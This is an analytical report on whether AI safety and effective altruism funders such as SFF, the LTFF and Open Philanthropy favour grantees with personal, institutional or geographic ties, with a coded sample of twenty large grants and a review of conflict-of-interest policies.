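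He used "insiders" to mean people in the EA world, which mixes personal and institutional ties. He thought knowing them helped applicants in several ways. Insiders told applicants that SFF existed and what it wanted. Time was the recommenders' scarcest resource, and a recommender who knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, could skip hours of research. Recommenders were also more comfortable with organizations that had an EA label and gave them the benefit of the doubt. He reported that some applicants got six-figure or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. He wrote that if he served again, he would hire people to look into every organization before the recommenders started.

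SFF had no formal link to EA, but most of the $9.6 million distributed in his round went to organizations with explicit EA branding. He did not report how many good applicants lacked that branding. He came to the job with strong objections to EA, including a worry that it was becoming an "insider-biased system", but he praised the other recommenders for their effort and fairness. His account is one participant's impression of a single round.

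In the 2021 round, the recommenders had more money than good places to put it, so an applicant mostly had to pass a threshold rather than beat the others. That may have changed by 2024. After a second turn as a recommender, Zvi wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that there were now lots of great opportunities. When money is scarcer, a recommender has to choose among good applicants, and a personal recommendation could make more difference.

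### Giving someone else the budget

Some funders give a trusted person a budget to hand out, which is called regranting. SFF calls these people speculators, and they make quick grants outside the S-process. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to pass on to charitable organizations as he saw fit, ideally for work related to the survival and flourishing of civilization. He invited applications from his readers, who could therefore seek some of Tallinn's money without knowing anyone at SFF.

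Speculators also help decide which applications the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) see. A speculation grant guarantees an applicant a place in a round, and SFF says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A recommender can add an application directly, but this is rare. SFF now automatically requests a speculation grant for everyone who fills in its form, so Mei wouldn't have to know to ask for one, but she would still need a speculator to like her proposal. The 95% figure leaves out applicants who never got that far, so it doesn't measure how many strangers the speculators passed over.

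Regranting spreads decisions among more people, which helps outsiders only if those people have different contacts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adjusts the budget of each of its regranters, called speculators, over time through a mechanism it calls "impact futures", according to its page about the program.

### Scores at the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained in August 2023 that it assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score was above a threshold. This threshold had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but it rose to 2.9 when donations were low and applications were more numerous and better than usual. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, or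 30%.

Suppose three managers gave Mei scores of 3, 3 and 2. Her average of 2.67 would have passed the 2.5 threshold in July 2023 and failed a month later. If one manager had liked her a little more and scored her a point higher, her average would have been 3 and she would have passed both times. Personal knowledge could easily decide a case this close, but it would have made no difference to an obviously excellent or hopeless application, which the managers didn't try to score precisely.

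Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described a typical borderline case. A student or recent graduate of an elite university asks for six to twelve months' pay to do research that the managers don't find especially compelling. The applicant has often shown interest by joining a local EA group, attending an EA conference or taking part in a reading group on existential risk. Further signs of dedication would have raised Zhang's opinion, and so would a better track record or exceptional talent. Rumors of sketchy behavior would have lowered it. A conference badge is weak evidence that someone can do research, but it's reasonable evidence that she won't lose interest in a month. The trouble is that Mei may be just as dedicated and have no local group to join. (She is also safe from rumors, since nobody knows her.)

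Recommendations also counted. In announcing its April 2019 grants, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) wrote that multiple people the managers trusted had recommended Shahar Avin, who was developing role-playing exercises about AI strategy. The managers also thought well of his past work. For Lucius Caviola, who wanted to study the psychology of effective altruism at Harvard, they cited a trusted EA academic's good impression of him. The managers did not name these people, so readers could not ask them what they had seen.

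### Should grantmakers use a scoring sheet?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after the main funders turned it down, so he had a stake in showing that they chose badly. In June 2025 he checked the LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He found six with experience in philanthropy outside EA. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held unrelated roles. He found nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and he asked readers to tell him if he had missed anyone.

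Green-Lowe's census is evidence only of institutional ties, and it has no comparison group. A cancer charity might also employ former cancer researchers who had never made a grant. His more interesting argument is that AI safety grantmakers can learn little from their mistakes. A malaria funder can check whether malaria rates fell, but nobody can yet check whether a paper on AI governance made a catastrophe less likely. So if the grantmakers learned bad habits from each other, experience might not correct them.

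Green-Lowe's remedy is a written scoring rubric. He had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where federal law required this kind of scoring. A rehousing program could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Where the organizers couldn't measure something, they described what they wanted in detail, and independent judges scored it. The scores were then published. Applicants knew what they had to do, and a grantmaker who wanted to help a friend would have had to record a false score. Green-Lowe thought most nonprofit staff would find that distasteful.

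He would let a grantmaker overrule a score she disagreed with, as long as she explained why in writing. Each grantmaker at a fund could also publish her own set of values. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of what it gave, on a couple of employees to design and explain rubrics for AI governance.

Green-Lowe says the funders used no formal criteria. An LTFF manager told him that no functional fund in the world had them, and that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. Green-Lowe answered the first point with examples of foundations that publish scoring sheets. An SFF recommender explained a decision about Green-Lowe's group by writing that he was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". That is sensible for someone who doesn't know Washington, but the decision then depends on which people he knows there.

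Another grantmaker objected that applicants would game any published target. If a funder gave points for meetings with congressional officials, advocacy groups might arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the total fairly approximated what it wanted. He pointed out that food safety inspectors publish their checklists, and restaurants mostly respond by washing their dishes. He thought that an applicant for a $1 million grant would rarely find it worthwhile to cheat on a good five-page rubric, especially if a person could overrule the result.

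This answer works better for advocacy than for research. Clean dishes and occupied beds are close to what the inspector cares about, and anyone can see them. A count of papers or citations may have little to do with whether a research idea is good, and Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance has almost no reliable measures of success. One LTFF manager once hoped to compare grants by how much each would reduce the chance of catastrophe per dollar. He later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guesses.

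A rubric could still make those guesses more consistent, because a manager would have to ask the same questions about Mei as about a former colleague, even if the answers predicted little. But a rubric that gave points for completing a well-known AI safety fellowship would favor people with institutional ties, just as a grantmaker's hunch might, and the published score would make the result look neutral.

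### What has changed since 2025?

The LTFF has closed. Its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had spent only a minority of their time on grants and that some of their other work felt more useful. Grantmaking was also legally complicated, and many of the grants that most excited them created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The successor has a full-time team, which should give it more time to check applicants it doesn't know. Its head, Lowe Lundin, worked on AI in venture capital and finance before he ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Loïc Watine, who has directed EA Funds since January 2026, spent 16 years at nonprofits, most recently as chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, which studies anti-poverty programs. Both have worked outside the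 EA world that Green-Lowe described, although Lundin's listed grantmaking jobs were all at AI safety or EA funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to broaden its network. For 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. In a LessWrong post, it also asked the public to suggest recommenders, including people working to prevent AI monopolies or broaden access to AI, and networks where it might find more. Most LessWrong readers belong to a network SFF already knows, though they may know useful people outside it.

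## How much of the money goes to groups with ties to the community?

Of twenty large AI grants that Coefficient Giving has made since early 2025, at least half went to groups that community funders had already supported. Those groups received at least 53% of the money and possibly as much as 93%. The range is wide mostly because one $160 million grant is hard to classify. If a tie instead means that a grantee's leaders once worked for a community organization, the minimum falls to 20% of the grants and 28% of the money. These figures are this report's own count, because published counts sort grants by topic, funder or recipient and don't record ties.

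### What the existing counts measure

In October 2024 a LessWrong contributor spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database, setting aside the policy grants and sorting the technical ones by research agenda, mostly from their titles. Technical grants came to about $28 million that year, and 68% of that money paid for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. Most of those grants came from an open call for benchmark proposals. Excluding evaluations, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

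This breakdown helped show which kinds of research were losing funding, but it sorted grants by topic, not by recipients' ties to the community. It would have put a benchmark grant to a grantmaker's old colleague in the same category as one to a stranger.

Open Philanthropy's grant labels were once slightly more useful for identifying groups with ties to the community. In 2022 it filed some grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", including $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square and $4.5 million for Lightcone. But the label describes a grant's purpose, not the recipient's ties. Open Philanthropy filed the $10.7 million it gave that August to Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, under AI risk, although one of Redwood's leaders had worked at MIRI.

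An older spreadsheet, partly guesswork, estimates the field's budgets by organization. Its 2016 figures add up to about $6.6 million, including about $1.6 million spent inside AI companies. Two community institutions, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, accounted for roughly half of the rest. Most of the groups were ordinary academic projects, and more than two dozen university projects had $130,000 or less each.

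The largest current list of AI safety grants is Trace, a database that Manifund's staff built from public records and their own estimates. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. Anyone can download the full database, so a reader who disagrees with the coding below could redo it on a much larger sample. Trace marks its estimates, some of which are large. For example, it itemizes only 9% of the estimated total given by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

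Even the official records have gaps. Manifund points out that Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out the $160 million grant to a new research group called Resolution, and two other grants that the funder has announced. The database lists 88 grants worth $286.9 million from the two relevant funds so far in 2026, which is less than the funder says it committed in August alone. *April 2023*, a report on the LTFF's payouts by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million, but 52 grantees had asked the fund not to publish reports on theirs. Someone using the published reports to classify grantees by their ties would miss roughly one in six, and couldn't tell whether those grantees were more or less connected than the others.

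### How to code a grant

The earlier definition of institutional ties excludes past grants. But many critics count past grants as ties, and funding is much easier to trace than employment, so the procedure records institutional ties and past grants separately.

1. List the grants in a fixed period, with the recipient, the amount and the date.
2. Write down the community organizations before looking at any grantee. The funders here are Open Philanthropy, Longview, SFF, the LTFF and Manifund. The other organizations are the Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Ventures and their projects, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities (an EA research organization), MIRI, Lightcone and the Future of Humanity Institute.
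3. For each grantee, record whether one of those funders had paid for its work before the grant, and separately whether any of its leaders had worked for an organization on the list.
4. Put universities, and institutes that already existed in 2015, in a class of their own, unless they are on the list themselves.
5. Where the records don't settle the question, call the grant unclear.

Universities need their own class because an earlier grant to a university is much weaker evidence of ties to the community. If Open Philanthropy once funded a laboratory at Berkeley, that doesn't show that a professor in another building has such ties. Without the exception at the end of that step, the Future of Humanity Institute would have been counted as part of Oxford.

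The lower bound counts only the grants with a recorded tie, and the upper bound adds all the unclear ones. Ideally two people would code the list separately and count any grant they disagreed about as unclear. One person did the coding below, so it probably has a few mistakes.

The share of grants and the share of money can be very different. BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses and now makes grants too. It has made 1,276, more than five times as many as Coefficient Giving's two funds list for 2025. Those grants total $9.15 million, about 2% of the amount the two funds list for that year.

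### Twenty large grants

The sample contains the twenty largest AI grants from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, dated from about the start of 2025 to September 2026, whose recipient and amount could be found. Coefficient Giving announced the $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute and the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Manifund lists the BlueDot grant. Two more come from Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant records: *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The rest come from Open Philanthropy's grants list and its short explanations of individual grants.

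The table omits some of the funder's twenty largest grants. Its sixteen grants from around 2025 add up to about $100 million, while the funder's two relevant funds list $409 million for that year, so some missing grants must be larger than the ones at the bottom of the table.

| Grantee | $ million | Class | Earlier community funding on record | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160.0 | Unclear | Through a group that merged into it | Unclear |
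| Redwood Research | 70.0 | Tied | 2022 | Bay Area |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 68.0 | Tied | 2022 and 2025 | Unclear |
| FAR.AI | 28.7 | Tied | April 2025 | Bay Area |
| BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | Tied | 2022 | UK, later Bay Area |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 11.5 | Tied | April 2024 | Elsewhere in US |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10.0 | No tie found | None | Unclear |
| RAND | 6.0 | Established institute | July 2024 | Elsewhere in US |
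| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | 5.4 | University | Not coded | UK |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 4.1 | Tied | 2022 | Unclear |
| MIT, AI trends research | 3.6 | University | 2022 | Elsewhere in US |
| GovAI | 3.0 | Tied | 2021 | UK |
| Global Shield | 2.3 | Unclear | Not settled | Unclear |
| Mila | 2.0 | Established institute | Not coded | Canada |
| Center for AI Safety | 1.9 | Tied | April 2023 | Bay Area |
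| SeedAI | 1.6 | Unclear | Not settled | Elsewhere in US |
| Timaeus | 1.6 | Tied | 2023 | Unclear |
| ARENA | 1.0 | Tied | July 2024 | UK |
| University of Texas at Austin | 0.9 | University | Not coded | Elsewhere in US |
| UC Berkeley, InterACT Lab | 0.8 | University | Not coded | Bay Area |

Redwood's figure is a minimum, since Coefficient Giving says only that the grant is worth more than $70 million. The table totals $408 million.

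| Class | Grants | Share of grants | $ million | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied by earlier funding | 10 | 50% | 215.4 | 53% |
| University or established institute | 6 | 30% | 18.7 | 5% |
| No tie found | 1 | 5% | 10.0 | 2% |
| Unclear | 3 | 15% | 163.9 | 40% |
| Lower bound for ties | 10 | 50% | 215.4 | 53% |
| Upper bound for ties | 13 | 65% | 379.3 | 93% |

Counting only the groups with a clear employment tie in addition to the funding gives a lower minimum. Four of the ten tied grants went to such groups. Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI before he helped set up Redwood, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, had been an LTFF fund manager. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grew out of Rethink Priorities, and GovAI had been a project of the charity that ran the LTFF. Together these four groups received $113.2 million, or 28% of the money. A search through the careers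 of every founder and director would probably find more ties, so the upper bound doesn't change.

Universities and established institutes received nearly a third of the grants but a twentieth of the money. Much of that gap comes from the four 2026 grants, which all went to independent nonprofits or new institutes and average $77 million. The sixteen earlier grants average a little over $6 million.

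Even an old, respected institution like RAND can have ties to the community. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the $6 million, and he put it into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Matheny had earlier founded CSET, another major Open Philanthropy grantee. If RAND and MIT counted as tied because of their earlier grants, the lower bounds would rise to 60% of the grants and 55% of the money.

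Counting ties also doesn't distinguish grants that renew support from grants that end it. The Center for AI Safety counts as tied because of its 2023 grant, but the $1.9 million in the table was an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations before the support stopped.

### One grant can decide the answer

Resolution accounts for 39% of the money in the table. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the nonprofit was only about a month old when it announced the grant. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and has no ties to the community under the procedure. But Resolution also absorbed Timaeus, a small research group that had relied on funding from Manifund and Open Philanthropy. The procedure has no rule for how much weight to give a merged partner, so it can't determine whether Resolution is an insider.

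Groups with ties to the community received 92% of the money if Resolution counts as tied, 53% if it doesn't, and 87% if Resolution is left out of the sample. Measured by number instead of money, the tied share changes by only five percentage points depending on whether Resolution counts as tied.

The size of the grant isn't settled either. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Counting only the firm part would raise the lower bound from 53% to 61%, even though the same groups got funded.

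So a critic and a defender could quote different percentages from this table, 92% and 53%, and both would be correct. Anyone who quotes a share of money should also give the share by number and say how the share of money changes without the largest grant.

### How concentrated is the money?

A standard way to measure concentration is to square each grantee's share of the money and add up the squares, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index is 1 if one grantee gets everything and 1/*n* if *n* grantees get equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equally funded grantees that would produce the same concentration.

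The table has nineteen grantees, counting Epoch once. The index is the sum of their squared shares. Resolution's share is 0.392, which adds 0.154 when squared. Epoch's two grants together add 0.031, Redwood's add 0.029, and the other sixteen grantees add 0.011 combined. The total is 0.225, about what 4.4 equal grantees would produce. Without Resolution, the index is 0.194, or about 5.2 equal grantees.

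Coefficient Giving's AI grants as a whole are less concentrated than those numbers suggest, because a list of large grants leaves out all the small ones. If the money to the same nineteen grantees were part of a $1 billion total and the rest went out in thousands of tiny grants, the index would be about 0.04.

The same index can be calculated for funders. Using Manifund's estimates for the field, it was 0.54 in 2025 and will be about 0.33 in 2026 if Manifund's projections hold. That is like going from just under two equal funders to three. The actual drop in concentration is somewhat smaller, because Moskovitz also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons.

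A grantee's list of supporters may not show how much it depends on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters, but the $28.7 million grant in the table would be nearly all of that sum. Resolution, by contrast, states that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at the start.

### Where are the grantees based?

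At least four of the twenty grants, worth 25% of the money, went to groups based in the Bay Area: Redwood, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley lab. Six grants, worth 6%, went to groups elsewhere in the United States or Canada, and three, worth 2%, went to groups in the United Kingdom. Six more, worth 60%, went to groups with staff in several places or no clear base on record, including Resolution and Epoch.

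The remaining group, BlueDot, was based in London when it received its $25.6 million in 2025. According to Manifund, it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. Counting BlueDot as a Bay Area group raises the minimum to 31% of the money, but the grant came before the move, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the funder chose it for its location.

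If BlueDot and every unclear case are included, at most 55% of the grants and 91% of the money go to the Bay Area. The range between the minimum and this upper bound is too wide to show whether most of the money goes there. Even the minimum is high for a single metropolitan area, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have their headquarters there, and safety researchers have ordinary reasons to want to live near them.

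### A first grant makes an insider

Timaeus counts as tied because four regrantors gave it a total of $143,000 in August 2023. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal for Manifund's regranting program, describes this as the initial funding that let the group start. Timaeus later received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and then merged into Resolution. Someone coding Timaeus in July 2023 would have found no earlier funding to record.

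ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, probably started further outside the network. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, was running it part-time on about $35,000 a year and supporting himself by consulting when two regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has since received grants from Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. Both stories show how an outsider can be counted as an insider a few years later. They were selected for an appeal as its best successes, so they can't show how often a small grant leads to a large one.

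Any count of recent grants will therefore find many insiders if the funder renews grants that went well. All ten tied grants in the table are tied by earlier funding, and only four also have a known employment tie. An outside group that did good work and had its grant renewed twice looks the same in the table as a group run by the funder's old friends.

The remedy is to classify each grantee by its ties just before its first grant from any community funder, and to keep that classification for later grants. For Epoch, that means going back to 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave it just under $2 million. Its two grants in the table would then count as tied only if its founders already had a connection to the community. Doing this properly would take a few days per hundred grants, since someone would have to find out who ran each group at the start.

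Coding at the first grant would still miss what happens when grantees become funders themselves. BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's career grants program in September 2026, and Coefficient Giving now sends those applicants to it. FAR.AI has a grant program too, paid for with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can only consider researchers whom experts with a strong track record have nominated, because it has too few people to evaluate more. A database shows the $12 million as one payment to FAR.AI, although the money goes on to people such as a Berkeley researcher who studies how to explain superhuman decisions in games like chess. Whether he counts as connected depends on who nominated him. (The page gives no date for the grant, so it isn't in the table.)

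### Who could have received the money?

Whether these shares point to favoritism depends on how many qualified people had ties. Let *g* be the share of grants that go to people with ties, and *p* the share of the qualified pool who have them. Then the success rate of people with ties, divided by the success rate of everyone else, is

*g*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *g*).

The pool's size cancels out, so only its composition matters. This table uses the lower and upper bounds by number from the twenty grants.

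| Share of the qualified pool with ties | Relative success rate if 50% of grants went to people with ties | If 65% did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The grant records don't show what share of the qualified people had ties to the community. If a tenth had them, those people did at least nine times as well as the rest, but if three quarters had them, they did worse.

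Nobody knows *p*, partly because it depends on who counts as qualified. If only people who have already published AI safety research count, *p* is probably high, since community funders have paid for so much of the field's training. If anyone who could do the work counts, *p* is probably lower, because the pool then includes Tsimerman and thousands of other able mathematicians, hardly any of whom have ever worked for an EA organization.

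Many grants also never had a pool of applicants. Manifund says that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, not through applications. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that grantmakers also create new opportunities "by headhunting project founders". When a grantmaker persuades an engineer to leave her job and start a lab, there are no rejected applications to compare her with. The people who lost out are those the grantmaker might have asked instead, most of whom will never know they were passed over.

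*We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by a team that was setting up a public database of projects seeking funding, says that established funders are especially well suited to repeat grantees and to "opportunities already in their networks". The team thinks smaller projects and independent researchers often fall outside those funders' pipelines. It wanted to serve those people, so it had a reason to emphasize the gap. Still, its description fits the table, where all nine tied groups had been funded before.

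Open applications give a better starting point, but the size of the pool isn't enough either. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications, and 50.0% excluding those it rejected without a full review, which implies that about a quarter never got one. Those applications don't belong in the qualified pool if most came from strangers who misunderstood the fund's purpose, but if some were good proposals in an unfamiliar style, excluding them would hide people the fund had passed over.

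A fund could answer much of this question from its own files. It would need to classify a random sample of rejected applicants by the same rules as the successful ones, and have someone who couldn't see the names judge which proposals were good enough to fund. Grants that came from headhunting have no rejected applicants, so the nearest substitute would be a list of the people the grantmaker considered approaching, if anyone kept one.

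## How often do grantmakers know the people they fund, and what rules apply?

The most useful public figure comes from one small round at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In August 2019 the fund made 13 grants worth $415,697 (Long-Term Future Fund, *August 2019*, 2019). One manager reported a friendship or a shared home with three recipients, and another knew at least three more through earlier work. Those six received 45% of the money.

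That was one round, seven years ago, at a fund that has since closed. Other funders have published ties only for individual grants, which can show that such ties exist but not how common they are.

### Friends and housemates at the LTFF

Alex Zhu, one of the LTFF's managers, explained four of the grants and disclosed a potential conflict of interest in three of them. Stag Lynn got $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills. He was living with Zhu at the time and helping him with odd jobs, an arrangement that lasted about six weeks. Roam Research, which makes a note-taking app, got $10,000. Its chief executive was Zhu's friend and former housemate. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics graduate student at MIT, got $20,000 for AI safety research. He and Zhu had been friends since they were undergraduates.

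Zhu gave reasons for each grant besides the friendship. He had doubted that Roam would ever have active users until he saw its recent progress. A MIRI researcher had recommended Siegenfeld. Lynn had won mathematics medals and helped to run summer programs for gifted students. Zhu admitted that he wasn't yet clear which projects Lynn would pursue, so the grant was mostly a bet on Lynn, whom he called smart, productive and altruistic. A housemate is well placed to notice those qualities, but readers can't check them.

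To compensate, Zhu added an assessment of Lynn by another manager, Oliver Habryka. Habryka also thought well of Lynn but, like Zhu, already knew him.

None of the three notes mentions Zhu stepping aside. Habryka described the procedure in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, left a comment in the voting spreadsheet. The other managers decided whether that manager should withdraw, and they had always agreed with the manager's own view. Any manager could also veto a grant. The fund published a conflict only if the conflicted manager's vote had mattered to the decision.

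If the managers followed that rule, Zhu's vote counted in all three cases. The rule also meant that when a manager withdrew, donors would normally not hear about the friendship.

Habryka didn't label his acquaintance with three grantees as a conflict of interest, and most people wouldn't. He had met Sören Mindermann, an Oxford doctoral student, while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, had helped with conferences he organized, and he had watched Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a novelist, run events. He used what he had seen of them as evidence that they would do good work.

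The fund could also judge someone without that kind of knowledge. It gave $36,635 to free Chris Chambers, a professor in Cardiff, from teaching so he could promote a journal format in which editors accept a study before anyone collects the data. Habryka relied heavily on a separate group's published analysis of the project, and said he probably wouldn't have been comfortable recommending the grant without it. For most applicants, nobody had written such an analysis.

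Personal contacts also affected who applied. A forum reader asked why so few of the fund's AI safety grantees had an online presence. Habryka answered that he was usually excited when active online contributors applied, but few did, and that some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Near the end, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) briefly discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

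The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the company's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It did not name the staff member who investigated the grant or mention anyone recusing themselves from the decision, although Karnofsky was normally one of the two people who had to approve each grant.

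The advisers' role is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer that took the risks seriously, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fit, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI, but it did not say which advisers it had consulted. It also talked to other AI labs and safety groups before deciding.

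Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding OpenAI did not depend on personal ties. OpenAI was one of very few groups at the front of the field, and Open Philanthropy thought it would be extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived within about 20 years. But that argument also applied to DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy distinguished OpenAI partly by how close the two organizations were. OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned", both organizations were in San Francisco, and their staff already knew each other, which Open Philanthropy expected to help them communicate. The grant therefore involved all three kinds of insider tie, and Open Philanthropy openly counted location and acquaintance in OpenAI's favor.

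### A trustee and an adviser

Five months later, Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $2.5 million. The recipient disclosed the tie this time. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the charity noted that Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was also one of its trustees. (The charity updated the announcement in December 2020, so it may have added that sentence later.)

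This is a more serious conflict than a friendship. A trustee has a duty to act in the charity's interest, while a grant investigator has a duty to the funder, which may be better off keeping its money. The charity did not mention anyone else taking over the decision. Open Philanthropy did criticize the charity, saying that its marketing was sometimes too pushy, its conferences sometimes favored prestige over intellectual content, and its research was not always useful. Those criticisms suggest that Beckstead's role didn't stop Open Philanthropy from seeing the charity's faults, but we can't tell from them whether it would have given $2.5 million to a charity with the same faults and no trustee on its staff.

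The charity planned to pass on about half the money as grants to individuals and local groups. Any favoritism in Open Philanthropy's grant to the charity would therefore have benefited people who had never dealt with Open Philanthropy.

In March 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism another $5 million to start a fund run by Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky investigated the grant himself. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* cites Shulman's extensive advisory work as the reason for choosing him, since it had given the organization a strong sense of what he could do. Open Philanthropy hypothesized that he could spend this first $5 million better than it could spend its own last $5 million.

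Nobody recused themselves here either, and it's hard to see how anyone could have, since the purpose was to back someone Karnofsky already trusted. Shulman gained control of the money rather than receiving it as income, but he also gained unusual freedom. In a parallel Open Philanthropy program, outsiders, including Shulman, recommended grants and then discussed their reasoning in detail with its decision-makers, a step the new fund let him skip.

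### What Coefficient Giving requires now

All three of these ties would now go through a formal process. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relationships that could overlap with their work and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored, and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team consults the organization's leaders and recommends what to do. The investigator may only have to tell the people approving the grant, may need an independent reviewer to assess it, or may have to withdraw completely.

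No fixed rule requires a partner, housemate or trustee to withdraw. The legal team considers how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor matters a lot in AI safety because, in a specialty with four or five experts who have all worked together, the investigator with the closest ties may also be the hardest to replace.

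Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, and suggests that they attend as observers or just give detailed feedback. It still allows board seats under some conditions, so the policy would make another dual role like Beckstead's less likely but not rule it out. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the earlier version, had no section on boards. It gave examples that the current one leaves out, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or one who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

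All of this disclosure is internal. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships in August 2017, the month of the Centre for Effective Altruism grant, and removed most of the old disclosures, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It thought some of them had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the grant. Outsiders can therefore see only part of the record.

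### Did the LTFF stop publishing conflicts?

Critics have said that the LTFF stopped publishing notices like Zhu's after August 2019. A single later notice would disprove the literal claim, and the fund's rules don't establish whether one exists. They do show that publishing such notices went from normal practice to optional.

The first change was that the grant explanations got shorter. Habryka (2020), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that the managers had not had time to describe the November 2019 grants in as much detail as before. Shorter explanations leave less room to mention a friendship between a manager and a grantee, whatever the policy.

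At that point, the managers planned to disclose some of their ties to applicants. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy they posted for comment, would have let a manager vote on a housemate's grant but required the fund to publish the tie. Managers would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative, a romantic partner, or someone who had been a partner within the past year, and those withdrawals would generally stay private. The fund would also have to disclose close friendships, defined as spending at least about four hours a month together one-on-one or in a small group, and past collaborations that took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake.

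The draft encouraged ordinary friends who didn't live together to disclose their friendship but didn't require it. Two of Zhu's three notes might therefore have been optional, because his friendship with Siegenfeld might not have been close enough to require disclosure and he no longer lived with Roam's chief executive. The drafters meant the policy to be stricter than the existing rules for the Centre for Effective Altruism's funds.

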